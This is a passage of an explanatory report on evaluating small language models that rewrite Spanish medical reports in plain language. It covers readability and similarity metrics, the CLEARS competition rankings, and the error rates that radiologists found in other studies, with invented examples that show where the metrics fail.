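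MEDICLARO should be better training data, since its three experts all followed the ISO standard. But it has only 150 rewrites, compared with 2,400 in the competition, and a model can start to memorise such a small set if trained on it too many times. The announcement does not say which tuning method the Madrid researchers used, or how their tuned models compared with the untuned ones.

### Whether medical training helps

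Training on medical text should make a model better at interpreting abbreviations and less likely to confuse two drugs, but in tests of Medical-mT5 the benefit depended on the model's size. García-Ferrero and colleagues compared it with ordinary mT5 on three Spanish datasets for finding terms such as diseases and drugs. Medical training improved the smaller version, with 738 million parameters, on all three, and raised its score on one from 61.6 to 72.2 out of 100. The 3B version, the size used in the Madrid study, scored slightly lower than ordinary mT5 on all three, for example 69.5 against 71.7. One reason may be that it trained on shorter stretches of text than the smaller version, which used stretches of 1,024 tokens.

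García Subies and colleagues trained an existing Spanish model further on their collection of clinical texts, and it improved on most tests of classifying documents and finding medical terms. But that model only has an encoder and does not write text, so the gains are in understanding reports rather than rewriting them.

In *To Adapt or not to Adapt*, Domingo-Aldama, De La Iglesia and colleagues (2026) at the University of the Basque Country tested models that generate text. They compared the general Llama 3.1 8B with medical versions of the same model, which isolates the effect of the extra training. One was Aloe-Beta, which other developers had trained on medical instructions. The others were the researchers' own Marmoka models, which had separate English and Spanish versions. They trained the Spanish versions on about 900 million words of Spanish medical text, plus general instructions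 so that the models would not forget how to follow them.

On English medical exam questions, the medical versions scored within about two percentage points of general Llama, sometimes above it and sometimes below. The gains were larger in Spanish. General Llama correctly answered 58.6% of 5,620 questions from Spain's exams for specialist health training. The two Spanish Marmoka models scored 2.3 and 4.7 points higher, while Aloe-Beta gained only 0.6. On a second Spanish set of 125 questions, both Marmoka models gained 4.4 points, or only five or six more correct answers. Marmoka's extra text was both Spanish and medical, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from more Spanish and how much from more medicine.

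The researchers also tested how robust the models' knowledge was by replacing the correct answer with "None of the others". General Llama's score on the large Spanish set fell from 58.6% to 31.0%. The Marmoka models scored about 5.5 points below that 31.0%, and Aloe-Beta scored 18 points below it. The researchers suggest that Llama may simply be more likely to choose that option, so its lead here may not reflect better medical knowledge.

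One part of the Basque study tested a skill closer to rewriting reports than answering exam questions is. The researchers had each model paraphrase questions without changing their meaning, then checked ten Spanish examples per model by hand. General Llama did best, closely followed by the Marmoka model that was also trained on medical instructions. Aloe-Beta often changed the meaning. In English it sometimes left out relevant clinical details or altered facts about the patient, such as demographics. Ten examples are too few to rank the models, but they suggest that a model can gain medical knowledge and still be worse at preserving what a text says, which matters more for a patient's report than exam results.

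### Small models on real hospital letters

The Lausanne researchers had six small models turn 14 real French discharge letters from the internal medicine department into notes for patients, after removing identifying details. The models had between 8 and 24 billion parameters, so even the smallest was larger than any in the Madrid study. The researchers used prompts alone, without examples or fine-tuning, and two French-speaking clinicians rated the results.

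No model's notes scored as easier to read than the original letters, and some scored as harder. The clinicians were also dissatisfied with the readability and very dissatisfied with the tone. They rated the accuracy of the diagnoses, the completeness and the safety between neutral and satisfactory. The treatment plans and patient instructions, which a patient has to act on at home, scored below neutral.

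Two of the six were Meditron3 models, medical versions of general models, and they did worse than the general models they came from. In a separate test, the researchers had the models translate 20 discharge letters into English. The clinicians found invented content in 11 translations by the larger Meditron3 model, compared with 2 by Phi4, the general model it was based on. The researchers traced the Meditron3 model's poor translations to its fine-tuning, in which the developers had cut off the output at 1,000 tokens. The model could take in a long letter but had not learned to write a long answer. Fine-tuning a model on whole clinical cases could cause the same problem if the outputs are cut short.

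These results count against using a small model with only a prompt. They are weaker evidence against small models in general, because the study used only 14 letters, no patients rated the notes, and the prompt was in English although the letters were in French. The study also left out fine-tuning, because many hospitals lack the computing power for it.

Another of their tests suggests that fine-tuning can help a lot. The models had to find names, dates and other identifying details in hospital documents. The best of the six scored 0.34 out of 1, while a much smaller French model that the hospital had fine-tuned on 3,010 of its own annotated documents scored 0.94. But finding a name is far simpler than rewriting a letter, and 3,010 documents is about 60 times as many as the 50 cases in MEDICLARO.

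## Scoring the rewrites automatically

If six models each rewrite 50 cases, they produce 300 texts, and each extra prompt can add hundreds more. Experts would need weeks to read them all closely, so researchers usually start with scores that a computer can calculate quickly. UC3M does not give the formulas behind the Madrid study's five measures, so the best guide to them is the team's other work. Moreno and colleagues scored similarity and readability in their 2025 competition entry, and Moreno and Martínez name further measures in their 2026 paper, though the Madrid study may have used different ones.

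One line from an invented report can show how the main measures work:

> Bisoprolol 5 mg orally daily.

Bisoprolol is a drug that slows the heart. Suppose an expert's reference version is "Take one 5 mg bisoprolol tablet every day", and three models write:

- "Take 5 mg of bisoprolol every day."
- "You need 5 mg of bisoprolol once a day."
- "Take one 50 mg bisoprolol tablet every day."

The first two are correct. The last is a dangerous tenfold overdose.

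### Simplification

SARI, a common measure of simplification, compares a rewrite with the original and an expert's reference version. It gives separate scores for the words the model kept, added and deleted. For kept and added words, the score is 2PR/(P + R), where precision (P) is the share of the model's choices that the expert also made, and recall (R) is the share of the expert's choices that the model also made. For deleted words, the score is precision alone.

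For "Take 5 mg of bisoprolol every day", the calculation is:

- **Kept:** the model and the expert both kept "bisoprolol", "5" and "mg", so the score is 1.
- **Added:** the model added four words and the expert five. They share "take", "every" and "day". Precision is 3/4 and recall 3/5, which gives 0.67.
- **Deleted:** the model deleted "orally" and "daily", as the expert did, so the score is 1.

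SARI is the average of the three, multiplied by 100: 100 × (1 + 0.67 + 1)/3 = 88.9.

| Rewrite | Kept | Added | Deleted | SARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take 5 mg of bisoprolol every day | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 88.9 |
| You need 5 mg of bisoprolol once a day | 1.00 | 0.18 | 1.00 | 72.7 |
| Take one 50 mg bisoprolol tablet every day | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 79.2 |

The instruction containing the overdose scores higher than a correct one because it repeats more of the expert's wording. SARI penalises the wrong number no more than any other wrong word. The full measure also compares sequences of two, three and four words and averages the results, which lowers all three scores here but doesn't change their order.

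With several reference versions, as in MEDICLARO, an added word counts as correct if any expert used it. "You need" and "once a day" would therefore gain points if a second expert had written them. The researchers could also score each expert's version against the other two to find out what score a good human rewrite typically gets. Without that figure, it is hard to judge whether a SARI score of, for example, 40 is good or bad.

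### Semantic similarity

Moreno and colleagues calculated similarity in two ways and averaged the results. The first method counts how often each word occurs in each text and treats the two lists of counts as arrows in space. The cosine of the angle between the arrows is 1 if the texts use the same words in the same proportions, and 0 if they have no words in common. When no word occurs twice in a text, the formula is simply

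shared words / √(words in text 1 × words in text 2)

Compared with the expert's eight-word version, the three rewrites score:

- "Take 5 mg of bisoprolol every day": 6/√(7 × 8) = 0.80
- "You need 5 mg of bisoprolol once a day": 4/√(9 × 8) = 0.47
- "Take one 50 mg bisoprolol tablet every day": 7/√(8 × 8) = 0.88

The team counted words with a program called CountVectorizer, which by default ignores one-character words, including single digits. With that setting, changing a dose from 5 mg to 9 mg would not alter the score.

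The second method uses embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model computes to represent the meaning of a text. The program again takes the cosine between the two lists. *Disnea* and *falta de aire* ("shortness of breath") have no words in common, but their embeddings should be similar. The embedding model the team used processes only the first 128 tokens of a text by default, about a tenth of an average SAMFyC case. Researchers have to split a long case into parts to compare more than the openings.

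BERTScore, which Moreno and Martínez also name, uses an embedding for each word in its context. The program matches each word in the rewrite to the most similar word in the reference version and averages the similarities to get the precision. It then matches each word in the reference to the rewrite to get the recall. If the rewrite omits a warning, the recall falls because the words of the warning have no good match. A precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.75, for example, give a combined score of 0.80. BERTScore gives credit for synonyms, but it may barely penalise the overdose, because "5" and "50" occur in similar contexts and tend to have similar embeddings.

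BERTScores are comparable only if they come from the same underlying language model. *CardiffNLP at CLEARS-2025*, by Ayesh, Gutiérrez-Rolón and Alva-Manchego, describes a rival to the Madrid team's entry in the CLEARS competition. In a sample of 200 texts, the experts' plain-language versions had an average BERTScore of 0.75 against the originals, while 0.9 is common in English studies.

The meaning of a similarity score also depends on which text the program compares with the rewrite. Similarity to the reference version shows how close a model comes to the expert's wording and choice of content. Similarity to the original shows how much the model preserved, so a model can get a perfect score by changing nothing. Ayesh and colleagues found that Llama 3.2 3B, one of the models in the Madrid study, sometimes left the text unchanged. The announcement does not say which comparison the Madrid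 researchers used.

### Factual consistency

AlignScore is the only text measure discussed so far that aims to catch errors like the overdose. Moreno and Martínez include it among the scores that could help decide which rewrites an expert should review. It compares the rewrite with the original rather than with a reference version:

1. The program divides the original into passages of about 350 tokens, which makes about four for an average SAMFyC case.
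2. It divides the rewrite into sentences.
3. A language model estimates, for each sentence and each passage, how likely it is that the passage supports the sentence.
4. The program keeps the highest estimate for each sentence and averages these over the whole rewrite.

The language model learned to do this from millions of examples of related tasks, such as deciding whether one statement follows from another. If it works as intended, it should give "Take one 50 mg bisoprolol tablet every day" a score close to 0, because no passage in the original report supports that dose.

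But averaging can hide the error. Suppose a rewrite has ten sentences, and nine score 0.98 while the one with the overdose scores 0.05. The average is 0.89, so this rewrite would rank above a harmless one in which every sentence scores 0.88. For a medical text, the lowest sentence score is more useful than the average.

AlignScore also does not penalise omissions or vague wording. A rewrite that leaves out the follow-up blood test can get full marks, because the original supports everything that remains. Ayesh and colleagues saw Llama change "2000 people" to "many people", which is true but less informative. A rewritten medical report might similarly change "one tablet every eight hours" to "several tablets a day".

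AlignScore was trained on English texts. To use it for Spanish, researchers would have to translate both the report and its rewrite first, or train a similar model on Spanish data. Translation could introduce an error or hide one. The announcement does not name the tool used for the study's factual consistency scores.

### Environmental impact

The usual way to estimate the environmental impact of running a model is to multiply power by time and convert the result to emissions:

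- energy in kilowatt-hours = power in kilowatts × time in hours
- emissions = energy × emissions per kilowatt-hour of electricity

Moreno and colleagues fine-tuned RigoChat for about 2.5 hours on an NVIDIA L4 graphics card, which draws at most 72 watts, so the card used at most about 0.18 kWh (0.072 kW × 2.5 hours). That would emit 27 grams of CO₂ if the electricity causes 150 grams per kilowatt-hour, or 108 grams on a grid that burns a lot of coal and causes 600 grams per kilowatt-hour. These figures exclude the rest of the server, its cooling, and the far larger amount of energy used to train the original model.

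In a hospital, running the model soon uses more energy than fine-tuning it. If one rewrite takes 30 seconds on the same card, it uses 0.6 watt-hours, so 300 rewrites use as much energy as the training run. The announcement does not say whether the researchers measured training, use or both.

A fair comparison needs the same hardware and the same texts for every model. It should also account for output length, because a model that omits half the report finishes sooner and seems more efficient.

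### Readability

In 2025 the team measured readability with the Fernández-Huerta index. José Fernández Huerta published it in 1959 as a Spanish adaptation of the Flesch formula for English. The score is

206.84 − 60 × (syllables per word) − 1.02 × (words per sentence)

Higher scores mean easier text, as in these two examples:

- 2.1 syllables per word and 20 words per sentence: 206.84 − 126 − 20.4 = 60.44
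- 1.9 syllables per word and 10 words per sentence: 206.84 − 114 − 10.2 = 82.64

Of the 22.2 points between them, 12 come from the shorter words and 10.2 from the shorter sentences.

Many publications print another version of the formula. Law (2011), in *Error in the Fernandez Huerta Readability Formula*, points out that this version subtracts 1.02 times the number of sentences per 100 words. A text with more, shorter sentences would then get a worse score, which makes no sense. The Flesch formula subtracts 1.015 times the number of words per sentence, so Law concludes that Fernández Huerta inverted the fraction by mistake. The two versions agree at 10 words per sentence, because 100 words then contain 10 sentences. At 20 words per sentence, the first example would score 75.74 with the incorrect version instead of 60.44. At 40 words per sentence, it would score 78.29 instead of 40.04.

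Both versions are in use. Moreno and colleagues describe the index in terms of sentences per 100 words and used what they call the original formulation, so their scores may contain the error. Fernández and Díaz, another competing team, print the inverted formula in *Integrating Linguistic Knowledge into Prompting Strategies for Spanish Text Simplification*.

Competition data can help identify which version of the formula a team used. In *Text Adaptation to Plain Language and Easy Read via Automatic Post-Editing Cycles*, Calleja, Ponce and Etchegoyhen found that the 607 original test texts averaged 2.12 syllables per word and 17.58 words per sentence. For these averages, the corrected formula gives 61.7 and the inverted one gives 73.8. Calleja and colleagues report 59.1, so their program probably used the corrected formula. Fernández and Díaz report 75.5 for the same texts, which suggests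 the inverted one. But they also report 51.4 for a set of training texts, which seems too low for the inverted formula, so something else may have differed too.

Programs also count syllables differently. The Madrid team used pyphen, which finds where a word can break at the end of a line. By default, it never leaves a single letter on its own, so it counts *una* as one syllable instead of two. Such undercounting makes a text seem easier to read.

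Researchers may interpret the same score differently. Moreno and colleagues equate 69.72 with the second or third year of Spanish secondary school, when pupils are about 13 to 15. On the scale that Fernández and Díaz give, 60 to 70 corresponds to ages 10 to 12.

No version of the formula takes medical accuracy into account. For example:

> Tome una pastilla de 5 mg de bisoprolol cada mañana.

The sentence means "Take one 5 mg bisoprolol tablet every morning". It has 10 words and 20 syllables, counting "5" and "mg" as one syllable each. Its score is 206.84 − 120 − 10.2 = 76.64. With 50 mg instead of 5 mg, the number of words and syllables stays the same, and so does the score:

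| Dose | Words | Syllables | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mg | 10 | 20 | 76.64 |
| 50 mg | 10 | 20 | 76.64 |

If the writer spelled out the numbers, using *cincuenta* instead of *cinco* would add one syllable and lower this short sentence's score by six points. In a 200-word report, the same change would lower the score by only 0.3 points. The drop would not reflect the danger, since a safe dose with an equally long name would lower the score by the same amount.

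The formula does not take into account how familiar words are either. In Spanish, *edema* and the everyday word *hinchazón* ("swelling") both have three syllables, so replacing *edema* with *hinchazón* helps the patient but does not change the score. The formula also ignores headings, the order of the information, the order of words within each sentence, and whether the text tells readers what to do.

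### First for similarity, last for readability

The official CLEARS results show how much a ranking can depend on the choice of score. Four teams entered the plain-language task. The organisers measured how similar the rewrites were to the experts' versions, and used the Fernández-Huerta index to measure readability. The last column is the average of the two scores, with similarity multiplied by 100.

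| Team | Similarity | Readability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicomtech, San Sebastián | 0.70 | 82.98 | 76.5 |
| Cardiff University | 0.70 | 78.81 | 74.4 |
| UC3M | 0.75 | 69.72 | 72.4 |
| Universidad Complutense de Madrid | 0.71 | 70.42 | 70.7 |

UC3M came first for similarity and last for readability, which put it third on the average of the two scores. (Calleja and colleagues, the Vicomtech team, report their own average as 79.49, but their two scores average 76.49.) UC3M would come first overall only if similarity counted for about 73% or more of the total. The organisers had not announced any weights. In their later paper, Moreno and Martínez suggest weights of 0.4 for readability, 0.3 for fidelity to the meaning and 0.3 for clear structure. The competition did not score structure, but with the other two weights UC3M would again have come third.

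Moreno and colleagues attribute their result to a deliberate choice. They found that the experts' versions in the training data mostly deleted material or made small changes, with little rewording. The team believed its usual methods would have made the texts clearer but less like those versions. It did not know how the organisers would weigh the scores, so it chose a prompt meant to preserve the content and change the text only lightly.

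That explains why the team preferred similarity, but not why its readability score was so much lower than expected. The same prompt had scored 81.90 in the team's own tests, about 12 points above the official result. Different ways of calculating the index may explain much of the gap. Using its own program, the Cardiff team calculated a score of 91.66 for its output on the full test set, but the official score was 78.81. Fernández and Díaz, from the Complutense team, calculated at least 80.84 for their output, but the official score was 70.42. Both teams' official scores were 10 to 13 points lower even though the test set was the same, so UC3M's texts may not have been much harder to read than the team expected.

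The inconsistencies that the team criticised in the experts' versions matter for scoring as well as for training. If a reference version omits something important, a model wrongly loses points for keeping it. The team also found no clear evidence that the experts had applied ISO 24495-1. According to ODESIA's *CLEAR-2025* (2025), the record of the dataset, experts in text adaptation wrote and validated the texts following accessibility guidelines. Both accounts may be true, because experts can follow guidelines and still write inconsistently.

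The originals were also a weak test of simplification. Fernández and Díaz point out that these texts were not very complex, whereas plain language is meant for documents that ordinary readers find hard. Medical reports leave much more room for improvement.

The similarity score also does little to distinguish rewriting from copying. Calleja and colleagues compared the training originals with the experts' versions and found an average similarity of 0.70, so a team that submitted those originals unchanged would have scored about 0.70. Vicomtech and Cardiff thoroughly rewrote their texts and also scored about 0.70 in the competition, although the organisers counted words slightly differently and used other texts. UC3M's winning score of 0.75 was not much higher.

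High readability scores can be just as misleading. Vicomtech's system had a Llama model with eight billion parameters revise each text up to five times. It kept each new version only if the average of its readability and its similarity to the original had improved. The team also prompted the model to use words with as few syllables as possible, which is what the readability index measures. On the team's 240 development texts, readability rose from 65.4 to 72.3 over these rounds, while the experts' versions scored 60.9. These scores don't measure whether readers understood the system's texts better than the experts' versions. Once a system uses a score to choose its output, a high score is weak evidence of quality. The extra rounds also take more computing time and energy.

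Calleja and colleagues acknowledge that the readability index may not suit plain language. Moreno and colleagues say that both competition scores capture only surface features and can penalise good rewording. They recommend adding measures of factual consistency and tests with users.

### Two larger models and human experts

Whether a model appears to write more simply than an expert can also depend on the score used. Githinji, Melliou and colleagues (2025) tested Mistral-Small 3 (24 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (32 billion) in *An Architectural Advantage of the Instruction-Tuned LLM in Containing the Readability-Accuracy Tension*. Both models are several times the size of the largest ones in the Madrid study. They used 750 English biomedical abstracts, each with a plain-language version by human experts. In a zero-shot prompt, they told the models to rewrite each abstract sentence by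 sentence and not to summarise.

| Measure | Human experts | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARI | – | 42.41 | 38.14 |
| BERTScore | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Flesch score (higher is easier) | 39.77 | 42.09 | 43.58 |
| Dale-Chall school grade (lower is easier) | 9.40 | 12.31 | 12.41 |
| Words per sentence | 23.39 | 20.48 | 20.23 |
| Length compared with the original | 1.09 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

The experts have no SARI score because their versions were the references. Mistral matched the experts on BERTScore, which measures how well the meaning was preserved, and Qwen scored slightly lower. Both models' texts scored as easier to read than the experts' on the Flesch formula, Mistral's by 2.3 points and Qwen's by 3.8. But the models' sentences were about three words shorter, which alone adds about three points, more than Mistral's entire lead and most of Qwen's.

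The Dale-Chall formula also uses sentence length, but it measures how familiar the words are, using a list of 3,000 words that American fourth-graders (aged nine or ten) can easily read. By this measure, the experts' versions suit ninth-graders and the models' versions suit twelfth-graders. Familiar words probably help patients more than sentences three words shorter, so the Dale-Chall result is more relevant here.

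The models scored better than the experts on four of the six readability formulas and worse on the other two, Dale-Chall and Gunning Fog. The four on which the models did better are so closely correlated, at 0.8 or more, that together they provide little more evidence than one of them would.

The experts made the abstracts 9% longer, while the models made them 15–17% shorter despite the ban on summarising. Explaining a term usually takes more words than using it, so the experts' extra length is unsurprising. The models may have cut important information. Their shorter rewrites tended to have lower BERTScores. The correlation between length and score was 0.6 for the models and 0.2 for the experts.

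Githinji and colleagues attribute Mistral's better balance to its being what they class as a model tuned to follow instructions, while they class Qwen as one with added reasoning training. One model of each type is too few to support this explanation, because the two also differ in size, developer and training data. The researchers also say the comparison needs more models.

The averages also leave out failures, because the researchers scored only answers that came back in the required format. On an extra set of abstracts about cancer and traditional Chinese medicine, 85% of Mistral's answers were in that format. A hospital would have to count the failures too, since the patients affected would get no usable rewrite.

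## What the comparison found, and the errors in the rewrites

None of the six models came first on everything. According to UC3M, Llama 3.2 3B had the most balanced profile across efficiency, robustness and overall performance, while RigoChat-v2 7B stood out when output quality and readability were the priority. The announcement gives no scores, so the size of either lead is unknown. It also does not define robustness, which usually means that a model's results stay steady when the texts or prompts change.

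The announcement does not include rankings for the other four models. UC3M does not single out Medical-mT5, the only one adapted to medicine. This is consistent with the earlier tests, in which medical training did little to improve a model of that size. RigoChat's result is unsurprising because it beat Salamandra 7B with every prompt in the team's 2025 tests.

### How the weights change the ranking

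As in the CLEARS competition, the overall ranking depends on how much each quality counts. These are invented scores out of 100 for two imaginary models:

| Invented scores | Efficiency | Robustness | Output quality | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 90 | 80 | 70 | 70 |
| Larger model | 50 | 65 | 85 | 85 |

The smaller model scores higher, 77.5 to 71.25, when all four qualities count equally. Weighting output quality and readability at 40% each and the other two at 10% each puts the larger model ahead, 79.5 to 73. The larger model leads once quality and readability together make up more than about 65% of the total.

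Each hospital has to decide how much weight to give criteria such as output quality and efficiency. Llama 3.2 3B and RigoChat both fit on one 24 GB graphics card, and the electricity for a rewrite costs far less than the doctor's time spent correcting it. For a hospital with such a card, output quality should probably count most. A clinic with only an ordinary laptop may have to put efficiency first.

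Weighting scores is a poor way to handle dangerous errors, because in any average a good score on another measure can offset them. If the larger model got the dose wrong in one rewrite out of ten, its readability score of 85 would not make those rewrites safe. Setting a limit on dangerous errors and ranking only the models below it would be safer. That requires an error rate for each model, which the announcement does not give.

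### Three kinds of error in one invented report

The Madrid researchers found oversimplification, clinical hallucinations and incoherence in all four model families. Two of the families include models of two sizes, so this does not necessarily mean that all six models made all three kinds of error. The announcement does not quote any of the faulty rewrites, but an invented report can show what such errors might look like:

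> Mujer de 58 a., fumadora, alérgica a penicilina. Neumonía en LID. Levofloxacino 500 mg/24 h, 7 días. Acudir a Urgencias si disnea. Rx de tórax en 6 semanas para descartar lesión subyacente.

A 58-year-old woman who smokes and is allergic to penicillin has pneumonia in the lower part of her right lung. She should take one 500 mg tablet of the antibiotic levofloxacin a day for a week, and go to the emergency department if she becomes short of breath. She needs a chest X-ray in six weeks. Pneumonia can hide a tumour on an X-ray, so the doctor wants to look again once the infection has cleared.

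Oversimplification removes clinical details that the patient needs. A model might write:

> You have a lung infection. Take one levofloxacin tablet a day for seven days. You will need an X-ray later.

All of this is true and easy to read, but the woman does not learn that breathlessness is a reason to go to hospital, or when and why to have the X-ray. She will probably feel well in a few weeks and may skip the X-ray. If she has a tumour, it could grow undetected for months.

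A reviewer who reads only the rewrite will not notice that an instruction is missing. The reviewer has to check the rewrite for each instruction in the original. A factual consistency score would not detect the omission, since it does not penalise omissions. Similarity to a reference version would fall, but it would also fall if the model left out something harmless, such as which part of the lung is infected.

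A clinical hallucination invents or alters a medical fact:

> Take one 500 mg amoxicillin tablet a day for seven days.

Amoxicillin is a penicillin, so the woman could have a serious allergic reaction if she found a box at home and took it. It is also a very common treatment for pneumonia, so a model could easily produce its name here. As with the bisoprolol overdose, the readability score would stay the same and semantic similarity would probably change little. A factual consistency score should catch the error, unless averaging over all the sentences makes its effect too small to notice. A reviewer can catch it by checking every drug name and number against the original.

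Some hallucinations are harder to spot because the model changes only how certain something is. For example, "You need an X-ray in six weeks because of the lesion in your lung" turns a possibility the doctor wants to rule out into a diagnosis. *Large Language Models in Radiologist–Patient Communication* (2026), a review of earlier studies, reports clinically relevant hallucinations and distorted qualifiers of this kind in about 2–7% of outputs. Reviewers therefore need to check words such as "possible" and "rule out" as carefully as doses.

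Incoherence, as UC3M describes it, means fragmented sentences or jumps that make a text hard to follow:

> You have pneumonia. In the right lung. Levofloxacin, one a day, for seven days. Go to the emergency department. If you cannot breathe well, in six weeks, a chest X-ray.

The rewrite includes all the main instructions, but the condition about breathing now applies to the X-ray. The woman might go to the emergency department for no reason, or wait six weeks for an X-ray when she is struggling to breathe.

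The readability formula gives this kind of writing a higher score. Splitting a 20-word sentence into four five-word fragments raises the Fernández-Huerta score by 15.3 points. A similarity score based on word counts ignores word order, so the misplaced condition would not affect it. Reviewers can usually spot incoherence without the original report. Someone who has not read it may even be a better judge, because a doctor who has just read it may put the pieces in the right order without noticing.

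The three types can overlap. "You will need an X-ray later" is an omission if the missing date matters, but an acceptable simplification if the clinic will call the patient. Experts often disagree about such cases. The same 2026 review reports agreement of only about 0.3 between raters of simplified radiology reports. CLARA-MeD's annotators reached 0.84 on a similar kind of scale. The announcement does not say who looked for errors in the Madrid study, how many rewrites they read or how they classified borderline cases.

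### What radiologists found in other models' rewrites

Most studies in which experts counted errors used radiology reports, which describe what a scan shows, and models much larger than those in Madrid. *Simplifying radiology reports with large language models* (Proff, Salam and colleagues, *European Radiology*, 2026) compared three models. Two radiologists at University Hospital Bonn wrote 60 fictional German reports, 15 each for X-ray, ultrasound, CT and MRI. The researchers gave every model the same zero-shot prompt, which asked for text at about an eighth-grade level, an explanation of each medical term at its first mention and no new diagnoses.

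GPT-4o is a commercial model from OpenAI. The other two, Meta's Llama 3 70B and Mixtral-8x22B from the French company Mistral, ran on the hospital's own servers. Two radiologists checked the rewrites together for errors. They counted an error as critical if it could harm the patient. For example, a rewrite might describe liver metastases, which have spread from a cancer elsewhere, as a cancer that began in the liver.

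| Model | Reports with a critical error | Minor inaccuracies | Flesch score (higher is easier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 of 60 | 1 | 46 |
| Llama 3 70B | 5 of 60 (8.3%) | 2 | 44 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 6 of 60 (10%) | 4 | 44 |

Only Llama and Mixtral made critical errors, but the models' readability scores were almost the same, so anyone choosing by readability alone would have had no reason to avoid those two.

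With so few reports, the error rates are uncertain. Llama's true rate could be from about 4% to 18%, and GPT-4o's could be as high as 5%. The researchers report that GPT-4o's lead over Llama is statistically significant (p = 0.025), but that p-value probably comes from an approximation that suits larger samples. If the two models were equally prone to critical errors, there would still be a 1 in 16 chance that all five faulty rewrites came from the same model. The evidence against the two open models together is stronger, since they produced 11 faulty rewrites and GPT-4o produced none.

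The study has other limits. One of the two reviewers had helped write the reports, which made their meaning easier to judge but the review less independent. Proff and colleagues also point out that they used only one prompt, so Llama and Mixtral may simply have responded less well to its wording. The rewrites averaged 244 to 275 words, more than four times the originals' average of 56. Most of the added text was explanation, which could introduce more errors.

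In a larger study in *Scientific Reports*, which also published the Madrid paper, researchers had GPT-4o rewrite 500 real neuroradiology reports on brain MRIs, spine MRIs and head CTs at a middle-school level. Two neuroradiologists independently checked the results for omissions, hallucinations and imprecise statements. Mass General Brigham summarises the study in *Using AI to Simplify Neuroradiology Reports Without Losing Accuracy*.

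The hospital group, where the research team works, describes the rate of clinically relevant errors as low but does not give it. "Low" could mean one rewrite in a thousand or one in thirty, and the difference matters to a hospital deciding whether someone must read them all. The researchers also had GPT-4o translate some rewrites into Spanish, and in a blinded comparison these translations did not differ significantly from those by human experts. That is encouraging for Spanish, but translating a finished rewrite is a different task from interpreting a Spanish doctor's abbreviations.

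*Large language models for simplifying radiology reports* (Alabed, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) combined the results of 38 studies covering 12,922 simplified reports. Only 17 of the studies assessed error rates. In the 13 that the researchers could combine, 7.2% of rewrites contained an error. Clinically significant errors appeared in 0.9% of rewrites (38 of 4,037), based on two studies. At that rate, a hospital that rewrote 2,000 reports a month would produce about 18 with a clinically significant error.

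The 0.9% is far below the 8% and 10% that the Bonn radiologists found for Llama and Mixtral. Different definitions may explain some of the gap, as may different models, since 35 of the 38 studies used OpenAI's. On a five-point scale, the clinicians in the combined studies gave the rewrites an average of 4.45 for accuracy but only 3.79 for the statement that a rewrite had no potential for harm.

*LLMs improve patient comprehension of oncologic CT reports*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a study in which radiologists checked cancer patients' CT reports that Llama 3.3 70B had simplified. They found factual errors in 6%, omissions in 7% and inappropriate additions in 3%. Omissions correspond roughly to oversimplification, and factual errors and additions to clinical hallucinations. So two of the three Madrid error types also occur in the output of a model ten times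 the size of RigoChat.

Other studies asked experts for ratings instead of counting errors. In a study of 30 emergency reports simplified by OpenAI's GPT-o1, three radiologists rated accuracy as "extremely" or "very" high in 69 of 90 evaluations, according to AuntMinnie's *LLM could help translate radiology reports for patients*. In *Evaluating the Quality and Understandability of Radiology Report Summaries Generated by ChatGPT* (2025), radiologists judged that 100 of 120 summaries represented the findings "extremely" or "very well". Such ratings are hard to convert into error rates because a radiologist may mark a summary down for a clumsy phrase, or give a high mark to one that is excellent apart from a single wrong word.

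None of these rates applies directly to the Madrid models. Family medicine cases often include several doses or instructions for treatment at home, which radiology reports seldom contain. The Madrid researchers also used much smaller models, but they tuned them for the task, which the Bonn team did not do.

### Experts' scores for models and for human writers

*Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* (Ondov, Xia and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a competition to rewrite English research abstracts for the public, sentence by sentence. The PLABA track ran in 2023 and 2024, so its systems are old, but in 2023 experts scored human rewrites alongside the systems' rewrites without knowing which were which.

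The experts gave each sentence −1, 0 or 1 on each criterion, and the organisers converted the averages to a scale from 0 to 100. A score of 96 could therefore mean that 4% of the sentences failed completely (−1) or that 8% failed partly (0), so it should not be read as a 4% error rate. In the 2023 results below, accuracy combines faithfulness to the original with completeness.

| Rewrites of 40 abstracts | Simplicity | Accuracy |
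|---|---|---|
| Best system | 91.51 | 97.65 |
| Average of four sets of human versions | 93.56 | 96.21 |
| Simplest human set | 97.25 | 92.95 |
| Most accurate human set | 89.62 | 99.15 |

The best system, a language model that the organisers prompted themselves, scored slightly above the human average for accuracy and slightly below it for simplicity. The human writers lost points too, and the simplest of their four sets was also the least accurate, which is a reason to have a clinician check the reference versions in MEDICLARO as well as the models' rewrites. The most accurate set was the least simple, but another scored above 96 on both measures, so writers don't have to give up one quality for the other.

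In 2024, experts scored 19 submissions on all 400 test abstracts. The most accurate one, from the University of Amsterdam, scored 97.72 for accuracy and 94.66 for completeness but only 48.81 for simplicity. The overall winner scored 92.32 for simplicity and 93.07 for accuracy, but 81.18 for completeness. It won because the organisers gave equal weight to accuracy, completeness, simplicity and brevity. For practical use, Ondov and colleagues recommend favouring more accurate systems, even if their text is less simple.

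The competition also shows that ranking systems by automatic scores can mislead. The best system in the 2023 table had also come first with the experts in an earlier round, yet it ranked 13th of 16 on SARI, even with four reference versions for every abstract. Systems fine-tuned on similar rewrites scored higher on SARI because their output was more like the references. BERTScore agreed with the experts much better than SARI did. The Madrid announcement does not say whether "output quality" comes from automatic scores, human readers or both, so RigoChat's strong result could partly reflect how closely its output resembles the three experts' writing.

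### Whether larger models solve the problem

Larger models seem to produce little incoherent text. In the second round of PLABA's 2023 evaluation, every system scored above 92 for fluency, and the human average was 97. The organisers dropped fluency as a criterion for 2024 because they expected models to keep improving. They had also found that a system needed a model with billions of parameters to compete. The Madrid models are at the lower end of that range, and the researchers still found broken sentences and jumps in the output of every model family.

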